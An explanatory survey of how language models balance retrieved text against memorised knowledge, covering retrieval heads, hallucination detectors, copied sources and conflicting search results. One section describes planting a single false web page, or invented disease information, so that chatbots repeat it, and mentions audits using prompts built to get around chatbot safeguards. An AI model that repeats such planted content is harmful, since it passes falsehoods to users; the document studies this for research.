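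Strict instructions to rely on the supplied text can also keep a model from answering from memory when the text contains no facts. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports a test in which six models received a notice that no facts were available. Under a prompt that restricted them to the supplied facts, they scored 0.035 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answers that runs from 0 to 1. Under a permissive prompt, they scored 0.299 on the same questions. The lower score came from following the strict prompt, but a tester who saw only that score could easily conclude that the models didn't have the answers in memory.

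### Irrelevant text

A retrieved passage can stop a model from giving an answer it knows, even if the passage doesn't contradict that answer. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) took questions that each model had shown it could answer and added one to four irrelevant documents. For example, a question about one person's occupation might come with text about other people's occupations. The prompt told the model to combine the documents with its own knowledge and gave "unknown" as an option.

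Given irrelevant documents, GPT-4o chose "unknown" on 50.4% of one set of factual questions. The share fell to 13.5% when a firmer prompt told it to trust its own knowledge, and to 0.5% when it had to write out that knowledge first. The model had the facts, but the irrelevant documents had kept it from using them. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, chose "unknown" only 6.1% of the time under the ordinary prompt. This fits the benefit of writing the knowledge out first, though the study can't isolate the cause.

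The size of the effect depends on the kind of fact. Cheng and colleagues report that models disregard their trained answer in over 60% of cases, but only for scientific knowledge. Jeripity Venkata cites their work as showing this rate across all domains. On commonsense questions, the GPT and Llama models reached up to 80% accuracy despite the irrelevant documents.

Some models take an answer from the irrelevant text instead of answering "unknown", which is at least a harmless failure. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one irrelevant passage, it said it was uncertain 72.0% of the time, gave its remembered answer 9.8% of the time and picked an answer from the passage 18.2% of the time. Llama2-7B picked an answer from the passage 92.4% of the time. Models also lose known answers in systems that run several searches. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) describes science questions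 that models answered correctly with no text but got wrong once retrieval began, at rates that varied widely by model.

### A weighing of two scores

A simple formula ties most of these results together. Give the passage's answer a score *s<sub>c</sub>* and the remembered answer a score *s<sub>m</sub>*. If the model must choose one of the two, the probability that it follows the passage is

$$p = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + e^{s_m}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_c - s_m)}}$$

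The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. A coherent passage raises *s<sub>c</sub>*, an absurd dose lowers it, and a famous fact raises *s<sub>m</sub>*. In the worked example for Claude, moving from the obscure film to the famous one reduced the gap from 3.0 to 1.2. The instruction about which source to use has a much larger effect. Claude's 99.1% with the sentence alone corresponds to a gap of 4.7, and its 7.6% under the own-knowledge prompt corresponds to a gap of −2.5. The two figures come from different numbers of questions, but a difference of about 7 is still several times the effect of a hundredfold increase in page views.

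Researchers can measure something close to these scores. Fouilhé and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that a model assigned to the two candidate answers. Wu and colleagues had a model answer with and without the document, then kept the answer with the higher probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on their test from 61.5% to 69.3%. The two kinds of probability had very different distributions, so the researchers then compared each answer's rank among others of its kind, which raised accuracy to 75.4%. However, GPT-4o now rejected a correct document in favor of its own wrong answer in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%.

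The formula scores only two answers, so it leaves out any other reply. After committing to an answer, DeepSeek V3 gave a reply that matched neither option 25.5% of the time. In a real assistant, the best reply may be to report both answers or to decline to choose.

It also treats the scores as properties of the two sources, when much of the variation comes from elsewhere. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the fact and the false statement the same and changed only the form of the question, from a plain "What is the capital of…?" to a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of…". The rate at which Qwen3-14B gave the remembered answer changed by 95 points. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models rely on memory more often as the surrounding text grows longer. Irrelevant documents can also lower the score of a remembered answer without supplying a competing answer, so the two scores aren't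 independent.

A false claim repeated thousands of times in the training data can score as high as a fact. The formula also describes only the outcome of the choice. Inside the network, attention heads that copy from the input and feed-forward layers that supply stored facts both contribute to the probability of the next token, and the model doesn't compare two finished answers in any single place.

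## How the network copies from context and recalls from memory

In open models, researchers can trace which parts of the network copy an answer from a passage and which recall one from memory, then switch those parts off to see what the answer depends on. Behavioural tests show how often a model follows a passage, but they can't identify the parts involved.

The models in these experiments are transformers, the standard design for language models. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. The list starts as a code for the token at that position, and each of the network's layers adds to it through two kinds of component. An *attention head* adds information from earlier positions. One part of the head sets how much weight each earlier token gets, and another determines what the head adds as a result. A *feed-forward layer* uses only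 the current position. It compares the residual stream with thousands of learned patterns and adds what is stored with the ones that match. Researchers usually treat these layers as the main store of parametric knowledge.

After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, or *logit*, for every token it could write next. Apart from a rescaling step, the logit of a token *t* is a sum:

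$$\ell(t) = \ell_0(t) + \sum_{\text{heads}} h(t) + \sum_{\text{layers}} f(t)$$

Here *ℓ*<sub>0</sub> comes from the starting code, *h* is what one attention head adds to the score of *t*, and *f* is what one feed-forward layer adds.

Suppose the answer so far is "The Tarnholt Bridge opened in", a snippet wrongly gives 1931, and the model has a faint memory of 1934. If attention heads copying from the snippet add 4 to the logit of 1931, and feed-forward layers add 2.5 to the logit of 1934, the gap is 1.5. Between the two years, the model then gives 1931 a probability of 82%. If its memory were stronger and added 5, that probability would fall to 27%.

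The sum makes the components look more independent than they are. Later layers take what earlier layers added as input, so switching off one head also changes what later components contribute. Adding up contributions can suggest which parts matter, but researchers have to intervene on those parts to confirm it.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues searched for the heads that copy from context (*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, 2024). They hid one sentence in a long, unrelated document and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. One such sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco on a sunny day is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. They counted a head as copying a token if the head put its greatest weight on that token in the hidden sentence while the model was writing the same token. A head's retrieval score is the share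 of the hidden sentence that it copies, averaged over about 600 tests. They call heads that score above 0.1 *retrieval heads*.

Only 3% to 6% of attention heads qualified as retrieval heads, and roughly half to three quarters of all heads never copied anything. Models trained further for chat or for longer documents kept nearly the same retrieval heads as the original model, which suggests that the copying ability comes from the first, general stage of training.

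A head could be active during copying without being needed for it, so Wu and colleagues switched heads off. Every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the hidden-sentence test when 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, were off. Scores fell much less when 50 random heads were off. With only some retrieval heads off, a model might recall the sandwich from the hidden sentence but omit the park. With all of them off, it fluently recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports the same difference between retrieval and random heads in newer models.

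Switching off retrieval heads also cut the score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, by up to 23.1% on more realistic questions about recent news articles. It made little difference when the model answered directly from memory, but it hurt performance when the model reasoned in writing first, probably because each step depends on details in the question or in earlier steps.

Counting exact copies misses heads that supply an answer in different words. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) instead measures how much each head's reading of the hidden sentence raises the logit of the right answer. In the paper's illustration, a head gives weight to "Eiffel Tower" but raises the logit of "Yuki", the character the question asks for. Switching off 50 heads chosen this way in Qwen3-8B reduced its score on questions that require this kind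 of inference from 0.401 to zero, where the score measures overlap with the right answer. Switching off 50 heads chosen by counting exact copies reduced it to 0.292. Recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic stayed near normal, so the damage was largely specific to using the supplied text.

### The active heads change from token to token

A ranking of retrieval heads is based on averages over many tests, but Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, looked at each token separately. They hid a randomly generated string in a long document and asked the model for it. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at some point. Of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps, only about 28% were active at both.

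Lin and colleagues then switched off the heads that were active at each step, which reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of top-ranked heads. With 20 of the active heads off, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, even though some of the top-ranked heads started copying in their place. The comparison somewhat favors the step-by-step method, because the researchers let the model write each token once and then disabled the heads that had copied it. But it shows that a fixed list can miss heads that a particular word depends on.

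The practical benefit was less consistent. Lin and colleagues used five heads to select which parts of a long input a model could see. Choosing the heads again at each step, instead of using a fixed set, raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 from 0.51 to 0.56, but the fixed set worked better for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

### ReDeEP's two scores

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) measures copying and recall separately to try to detect hallucinations. It defines a hallucination as an unfaithful answer given when the retrieved text is accurate and relevant. Its main data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked the hallucinations.

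The *external-context score* estimates whether the model uses what its heads attend to. For each new token and each head, ReDeEP takes the 10% of context tokens with the most attention and averages their representations in the last layer. It then compares this average, *e*, with the representation *x* of the new token:

$$E = \frac{e \cdot x}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert}$$

A score near 1 means the new token closely resembles the text the head attended to. The measure is rough, because a wrong year may closely resemble the right one.

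The *parametric-knowledge score* estimates how much a feed-forward layer adds from memory. ReDeEP converts the residual stream into next-token probabilities just before the layer and again just after it. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets, a measure of difference that is zero when they are identical:

$$P = \mathrm{JSD}(q_{\text{before}} \,\Vert\, q_{\text{after}})$$

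Despite its name, the score *P* measures only how much a layer changed the prediction, not whether the change came from memory. A layer that strengthened an answer copied from the passage would also score highly. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) reports that middle and upper feed-forward layers help link a response to the sentence that supports it, so these layers do more than recall facts.

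ReDeEP combines the scores from selected heads and layers:

$$H = \alpha \sum_{\text{layers}} P - \beta \sum_{\text{heads}} E$$

The researchers tune the positive weights *α* and *β* on labelled examples and average *H* over the response. A high value means the feed-forward layers changed the prediction a lot while the response drew little on the text the copying heads attended to. A second version compares chunks of text instead of single tokens.

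### Detection results and interventions

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher external-context scores in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones, and later feed-forward layers had higher parametric-knowledge scores in the hallucinated responses. Both findings are correlations. Sun and colleagues measured how well ReDeEP detects hallucinations using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. On RAGTruth, ReDeEP's AUC was between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the model and version, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The external-context score contributed most of this performance. In the token version for Llama-2-7B, that score alone gave 0.723, and adding the parametric-knowledge score raised the AUC only to 0.733.

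In most of the hallucinations Sun and colleagues studied, the model had apparently found the right evidence and then lost it before writing the answer. They took the part of the source that got the most attention during each hallucination and used GPT-4o to check whether it contained the relevant evidence. It did in 77.5% of cases.

To test causation, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with random noise and, in a separate test, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes made faithful responses less probable, and did so more than the same changes to nearby heads or layers. So these components affect whether the model can produce faithful text. The tenfold increase is weaker evidence about ordinary hallucinations, because a layer's output doesn't normally jump by that much. They also tried the reverse, strengthening the copying heads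 and weakening the feed-forward layers whenever *H* was high, and GPT-4o's ratings suggested that this reduced hallucinations somewhat.

The detection results look much weaker after a reanalysis by Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. RAGTruth mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarizing news and writing text from structured data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses to the structured-data task but only about half of its responses to the others. A rule that simply labels every structured-data response a hallucination gets an AUC of 0.71, almost as high as ReDeEP's. Within each task, the token version of ReDeEP did much worse than on the whole collection:

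| Task | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Summarizing news | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Writing from structured data | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| All three together | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The first row is the most relevant to search assistants, and its result is only modestly better than guessing. When Dubanowska and colleagues tuned ReDeEP on RAGTruth and tested it on another dataset with Llama-3-8B, its AUC was 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

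The same problem may affect the correlations behind the method. If structured-data prompts produce low external-context scores because of their format, nearly every head could appear linked to hallucination. The problem affects the interventions less because they compare the same responses before and after a change to the network.

### How irrelevant text weakens an answer

Irrelevant text can stop a model from giving an answer it has memorized. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They put sentences about computers before "The capital of Germany is" and measured the logit of "Berlin". A short sentence lowered the logit by 1.1 and a longer one by 2.3. Jeripity Venkata explains the effect by citing ReDeEP, which is less direct because it describes nearly the reverse failure, in which memory overrides an accurate passage.

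Kukreja and colleagues identified heads that attended to the added text and supported the right answer, "Berlin", less when that text was present. They then measured separately what the added text and the question each contributed through these heads. The added text raised the scores of related words but had almost no direct effect on the score of "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell mainly because the question contributed less. A head's attention weights sum to one, so any weight on the added text about computers leaves less for the question about Germany.

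Blocking about ten of these heads from attending to the context recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text across four tasks, and the models kept most of the benefit of helpful passages. This is good causal evidence that these heads contribute to the loss.

### Facts or copies?

Some heads seem to favor remembered facts over false statements in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three earlier studies of such heads. A typical prompt contains the word "Redefine", then the claim that Australia's official language is Indonesian, then the same sentence without its last word. The researchers used 10,000 prompts each for GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, all based on facts that the model could supply when the false claim was left out.

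GPT-2 normally gave the true answer to only 412 of its prompts. When the researchers multiplied two heads' attention to the false word by ten, the number rose to 5,274, because these heads lower the score of the word they attend to.

The heads suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true. Campregher and colleagues tested this by putting the true answer in the prompt and strengthening the same heads again. With attention multiplied by ten, both models gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia often wrote "the" or "also" instead. If the heads suppressed only false words, strengthening them should have made little difference.

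Some of GPT-2's true answers were probably copies too. In 62% of its prompts, the answer was part of the subject's name, as in a question about who makes the Toyota Corolla. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the rest. In Pythia the difference was much smaller. When the subject's name didn't contain the answer, strengthening Pythia's heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. Suppressing a false copy therefore helps only if something else supports the right answer.

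Heads also don't keep the same role in every case. One Pythia head favored the false word when the answer was a place and the true word when it was a language. Fouilhé and colleagues describe work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which heads switched between supporting the passage and memory after slight changes to the conflict. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that a single component can carry information from both sources. Labels such as "copying head" and "memory layer" describe tendencies, and changing one component may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

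A broader control elsewhere in the network may influence whether a model uses the context or its prior knowledge. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes an experiment in which Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between the two and found a single direction in one layer's internal representation that controlled the choice. An instruction such as "use your own knowledge" might work partly by shifting the representation along this direction, which would help explain why instructions so strongly affect whether models follow a passage.

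### Which models researchers have studied

The strongest causal evidence comes from experiments that switch off retrieval heads in models with up to 34 billion parameters. The evidence for other parts of the account comes from smaller models.

| Study | Models (parameters) | Causal test | Correlation or measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 6 to 34 billion, plus Mixtral 8x7B | Switching off retrieval heads | How often each head copies |
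| Gema and colleagues | 8 to 32 billion | Switching off heads that raise the answer's score | Where these heads lie in the network |
| Lin and colleagues | 3 to 13 billion | Switching off the heads active at each step | How quickly the active heads change |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 to 13 billion | Disturbing heads and amplifying feed-forward layers | The two scores and their link to hallucination |
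| Kukreja and colleagues | About 1.5 to 8 billion | Blocking heads from irrelevant text | What each part of the input contributes |
| Campregher and colleagues | 117 million and 6.9 billion | Strengthening attention to one word | Which heads favor the true word |

None of these studies tested a frontier model. The experiments require access to a model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for Claude, GPT or Gemini. The result for Mixtral is encouraging because Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward components. Neither Gema and colleagues nor Kukreja and colleagues tested that design. Frontier models follow false passages in ways consistent with copying, but other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

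### Why copying produces faithful errors

A head that copies 1934 from a correct snippet can copy 1931 from an incorrect one by the same process. In the "magic word" test, the model can perfectly copy a random string that it could not have learned as a fact, which shows that copying depends little on truth. An assistant needs this ability to report news from after its training, but it also lets the assistant repeat a false date.

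Stronger copying should therefore produce more correct answers and more faithful errors. If a model copies the page's answer with probability *c*, and the page is right with probability *r*, then

$$p(\text{correct copy}) = cr, \qquad p(\text{faithful error}) = c(1-r)$$

For example, suppose pages are right 90% of the time. Raising *c* from 70% to 95% increases correct copies from 63% to 85.5% of answers, and faithful errors from 7% to 9.5%. The trade is probably worthwhile here, but it gets worse as the pages become less reliable.

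A detector like ReDeEP would probably miss these additional errors. An error taken from the source resembles it and may depend little on the model's memory, so it should get a low hallucination score. If the model used its memory to correct a false claim from the source, the score might rise even though the answer was true.

Copying alone doesn't explain why models reject some false values more than others. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o accepted a false drug dose of 45 mg but rejected one of 300 mg. This may be because feed-forward layers add some support to every plausible dose, so 45 mg starts with a higher logit than 300 mg, but none of these experiments tested that idea. If so, a believable error would get support from both the passage and the model's memory, making it especially hard to reject.

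## When the search results agree

A search often returns several pages that give the same answer. Their agreement is strong evidence if each page got the information independently, but pages that copied the answer from another page add almost no evidence.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose the Tarnholt Bridge opened in either 1934 or 1931, nothing favors either year beforehand, and any one source is right 80% of the time. If the true year is 1934, a source gives 1934 with probability 0.8. If the true year is 1931, a source wrongly gives 1934 with probability 0.2. A page that gives 1934 therefore multiplies the odds for that year by 0.8/0.2, or 4. When *k* independent sources agree and each is right with probability *r*, the odds that they are right are

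$$\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{k}$$

If three independent sources agree, the odds that they are right are 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. Out of 1,000 questions, all three would be right on 512, all three would be wrong on 8, and they would disagree on the other 480.

If two of the pages copied the third, all three would always agree, and they would be right on 800 questions and wrong on 200. The odds that their answer is right would stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. A model that treated the copies as independent sources would give the answer 98.5% confidence but be wrong 20% of the time, about 13 times as often as that confidence implies.

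Many pages are neither fully independent nor exact copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for this case. If the sources' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *k* sources are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three sources count as 1.5, which gives odds of 8 to 1 (89%) in the bridge example. A hundred such sources count as slightly less than two. The formula assumes errors that follow a bell curve, so it is only approximate for a choice between two years.

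Sources can also share an error without copying each other. Two local historians who have never read each other's work might both mistake the year on a building's foundation stone for the year it opened.

### How much news is copied

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured copying in 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Software linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and left out the matches for many copies. The researchers examined 150 linked pairs and found that the most common reasons for the link were a shared news-agency story (52 pairs) and a common owner (40). Another 27 pairs were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices.

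The software recognized 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 versions that language models had reworded. Filters that look for matching text would therefore miss reworded copies, which are now easy to produce.

### How models respond to copies

Metales and colleagues also tested whether copies make models more likely to accept a claim. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that no model could check them against what it learned in training, and presented them as reports from invented news outlets. Four models judged each claim true or false. The table gives the share of false claims they accepted.

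| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

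The mistake here is to become surer of a claim because it has been copied. Accepting the claim isn't a mistake in itself, since the models had no other evidence and accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Llama and phi4 clearly became surer when they saw copies, and the note about the shared source made no significant difference to either. Gemini 2.5 Flash already believed most single reports, so it had little room to become surer.

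Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. But when the model could also answer "unsure", it called 11% of the claims true after one report and 59% after three copies. The note made it reject every claim, including the true ones. This was an overcorrection, because three copies of a story should count as much as one.

All four models are old. Shao and colleagues tested newer ones on a more controlled problem. A hidden fact had two possible values, and two sources each supplied three reports about it. Each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers specified in the prompt exactly how strongly the reports from one source depended on one another, so they could calculate the correct probability for each of 2,976 cases.

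Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the correct weights. At one level of dependence, three agreeing reports from a source were worth 1.70 independent reports, and both models weighted them at 1.70. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three exact copies as 2.9 reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna generally gave the reports too little weight, so it stayed too close to the starting odds.

The best models can therefore do this arithmetic when someone tells them how the sources are related. Search results rarely include that information, and the experiment did not test whether the models could work it out from the pages. A blanket instruction to count each source once is a poor substitute, because it made Opus's and Sol's answers worse when reports had the same source label but erred independently.

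### Credible sources and repeated ones

Who published a page also matters. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how source labels affect 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The study used 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organizations. The tables in each pair differed in one value, such as a date of birth. Labels attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users.

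The model had to choose between the two values. Schuster and colleagues measured how far the labels changed the probability of choosing value *A*:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with labels}) - P(A \mid \text{without labels})$$

They showed each pair in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first table would cancel out.

Every model preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Government agencies ranked highest overall and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

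Ranking evidence by its claimed source is a reasonable default, but a model usually can't verify the source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models weigh evidence differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing in the text confirms that source.

Schuster and colleagues then set one government agency against social media users in three arrangements:

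- **Two users, two tables.** Two different users posted the same table. The models' preference moved towards the users by an average of 33.9 percentage points, and all 13 models now favored them over the agency.
- **Two users, one table.** A single table named both users as its source. The preference moved by only 6.2 points, and the models still favored the agency.
- **One user, two tables.** The same user's table appeared twice. The preference moved by 30.0 points, and all 13 models favored the repeated table.

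Two users who agree can rightly outweigh an agency. If each user is right 85% of the time and they work independently, their agreement supports their answer at odds of 32 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 for an agency that is right 95% of the time. A second post by the same user adds no evidence, while one table credited to two users should count as much as a separate table from each. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and much less to how many sources it had.

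Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources supporting each option and to disregard simple repetition. These instructions weakened the effect, more for the repeated user than for the two different users, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better on Gemma-3-4B, a small model. Together with a prompt about credibility, it cut the effect of repetition by 78% in the contest between agency and users.

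The test was artificial, since the models read bare tables and chose an answer without first reasoning in writing. A model that reasons might notice that the same user appears twice, as Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed the note about a shared source.

### Many passages and the model's memory

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, from 2022, seems to show that a model relies less on its memory when many passages agree. It applied the answer swaps of Longpre and colleagues to all the passages retrieved for Fusion-in-Decoder, a system built to read many passages at once. The memorization ratio, Longpre and colleagues' measure of reliance on memory, was 14.1% for a system trained and tested with one passage, 2.1% with 50 passages and 3.6% with 100. On a second set of questions, it fell from 34.8% with one passage to 8.5% with 100.

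Yet the number of passages provided at the time of answering explains little of the drop. On the first set, a system trained with 50 passages but given only one when answering had a ratio of 0.4%. The training probably mattered more. A single retrieved passage contained the right answer for about half the questions, while a set of 50 contained it for 87%, so training with 50 could have taught the system that the answer is nearly always in the text. These systems are long out of date, but they show that a model can learn to rely on retrieved text even without several pages that agree.

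### Data voids

A *data void* is a subject that few pages cover, so one false page can dominate the search results. Breaking news and obscure subjects are typical cases. The results may all agree because nobody has published anything that disagrees, and the model may have learned nothing about the subject in training to check them against.

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tested this with a harmless falsehood. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes using a personal website with little traffic to publish an article about journalists' supposed talent for competitive hot dog eating. That one page changed what ChatGPT told people. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that researchers published information about a disease they had invented, and chatbots presented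 it as real.

A void can also fill with many pages that repeat the same falsehood. Lawfare describes how propaganda spreads across fringe outlets and AI systems then reinforce it by summarizing those pages. A model that weighs a claim by the number of pages supporting it would count this repetition as corroboration.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, almost double the previous year's rate (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). It partly blamed web search, because chatbots that had once declined to answer now drew on unreliable pages.

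A newer test gives a better picture of current products. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers put 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots with web access. About three quarters of the time, the chatbots debunked the story. They left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, though Google's still debunked most of the stories.

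The two results don't measure progress, because the questions differed. NewsGuard's audit included prompts written to get around the chatbots' safeguards, as Euronews (2025) explains. Google also told NPR that its questions were rare and unlike normal use. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as an everyday error rate, but data voids are most likely with rare questions.

NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools make more errors where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. NPR's own data fit this finding. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that succeeded. Those sites may have misled the model, or they may have been most of what it could find.

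### Before and after a fact check

If missing pages cause errors, publishing a good page should fix some of them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this with claims it was about to check. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim just before publishing an article, and again afterwards.

Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Several models misidentified an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. In one answer, a Gemini model falsely stated that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. This looks like a faithful error, in which the model accurately repeats a false source.

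After publication, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected its answer, as did those that had misidentified a Green Party campaign video. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact when they corrected their answers about an AI-generated image of Earth, but two other Gemini models continued to call the image real. Other errors also persisted, and Grok replaced one false statement about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, with another.

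The corrections suggest that one reliable page can change an answer, but other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, and Full Fact had no comparison group of claims it left unchecked. Full Fact also doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces instead of the consumer products. OpenAI added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that when it retested the claims, its website debunked them consistently.

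An assistant that changes its answer because of one accurate article may also change it because of one false article, as happened with Germain's. Being able to distinguish the two helps, but a model has little evidence to judge by when a claim is new and few pages support it.

### Agreement that makes an answer safer

Agreement between sources is most reliable when they could have contradicted one another. For the bridge, a newspaper report from opening day and the builder's records would be much better evidence than ten travel sites, even if all twelve sources gave 1934.

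One sign of separate reporting is that each page adds something of its own. Metales and colleagues compared pairs of news reports and counted the names, figures and quotations in the later report that did not appear in the earlier one. The median share of new items was 68% for independent reports of the same event and 21% for articles that a language model had reworded. But it was 57% for pairs that two of the researchers judged to come from the same source, because journalists often add details to an agency story. Checking for new details therefore helps to identify automatic rewrites, but new details are weak evidence that two newspapers investigated separately.

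Old pages can also agree on something that was true when they were written but no longer is. In a later study, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. No model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive civic questions, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. If a benefit rate changed last month, a dozen older pages may still agree on the previous rate, and the one page that differs may be the only correct one.

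A model is most likely to confidently repeat an error from its search results when it counts pages without knowing where their information came from. If an assistant can't tell whether three pages about the bridge share a source, its confidence should be between 80% and 98.5%, and closer to 80% if the pages use the same sentences.

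## When the search results contradict one another

Searching for the answer to even a simple factual question often returns pages with different answers. Researchers call a contradiction between retrieved texts an *inter-context conflict*. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) collected up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 questions that earlier researchers had labelled unambiguous, and had people check whether the results gave different answers. About 25% of the questions had such a conflict, 10% had at least three different answers, and 3% had at least four.

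One of the questions was when Kendrick Lamar's first album came out. Google's results suggested July 2, 2011; June 17, 2003; and the end of the 2010s.

The 25% figure is rough because only one person judged each question, and any two different answers counted as a conflict even if both could be true. At least half of the results supported a single answer in only 29% of the conflicts, so counting votes would not settle most of them. The checkers still chose the most common answer more often than they relied on trusted sources or common sense, and they seldom considered a page's date.

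### Why pages differ

The right response to a conflict depends on its cause. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) defined a suitable response to each cause. They had language experts read the Google results for 458 queries, sort the queries by the cause of the conflict, and pick out the correct answer where there was one.

| Cause | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
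| Different levels of detail | Pages date the Titanic's departure to "April 1912" and "10th April 1912" | One direct answer, with no expression of doubt |
| Different people or things | In police work, "CI" can mean confidential informant or circle inspector | Each answer, with what it refers to, but not framed as a debate |
| Outdated pages | Pages say that 35, 37 or 38 countries recognize same-sex marriage | The newest figure, perhaps with a note that older ones exist |
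| False claims | One page says a television season came out on May 30, 2017, the day it ended | The true date (April 4), without the false one |
| Real disagreement | Pages differ on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | A neutral summary of the competing views |

Cattan and colleagues count the first row as no conflict and the second as complementary information. The Tarnholt Bridge could belong in the second row or the fourth, depending on whether a page gives 1931 as the start of construction or as the opening year. A snippet may be too short to tell these cases apart. When they searched for when Toyota "first" came, the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that each year referred to a different event in the company's history.

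The most debatable response is the neutral summary for real disagreement. It suits a question about whether people are fundamentally good or evil, but this category also includes contradictory research findings. Giving a small trial and a large one equal space would be neutral but misleading. The collection also provides little evidence about false claims, because only five of the 458 queries returned one.

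Cattan and colleagues then gave models the queries and search results. Where there was a single correct answer, the responses included it about 90% of the time. But only 59–68% of responses, depending on the model, took a form that suited the cause of the conflict. When the prompt stated the cause, this rose to 88–91%. So the models could usually write the right kind of response but had trouble telling which kind to write. When asked to identify the cause, they were right 53–65% of the time.

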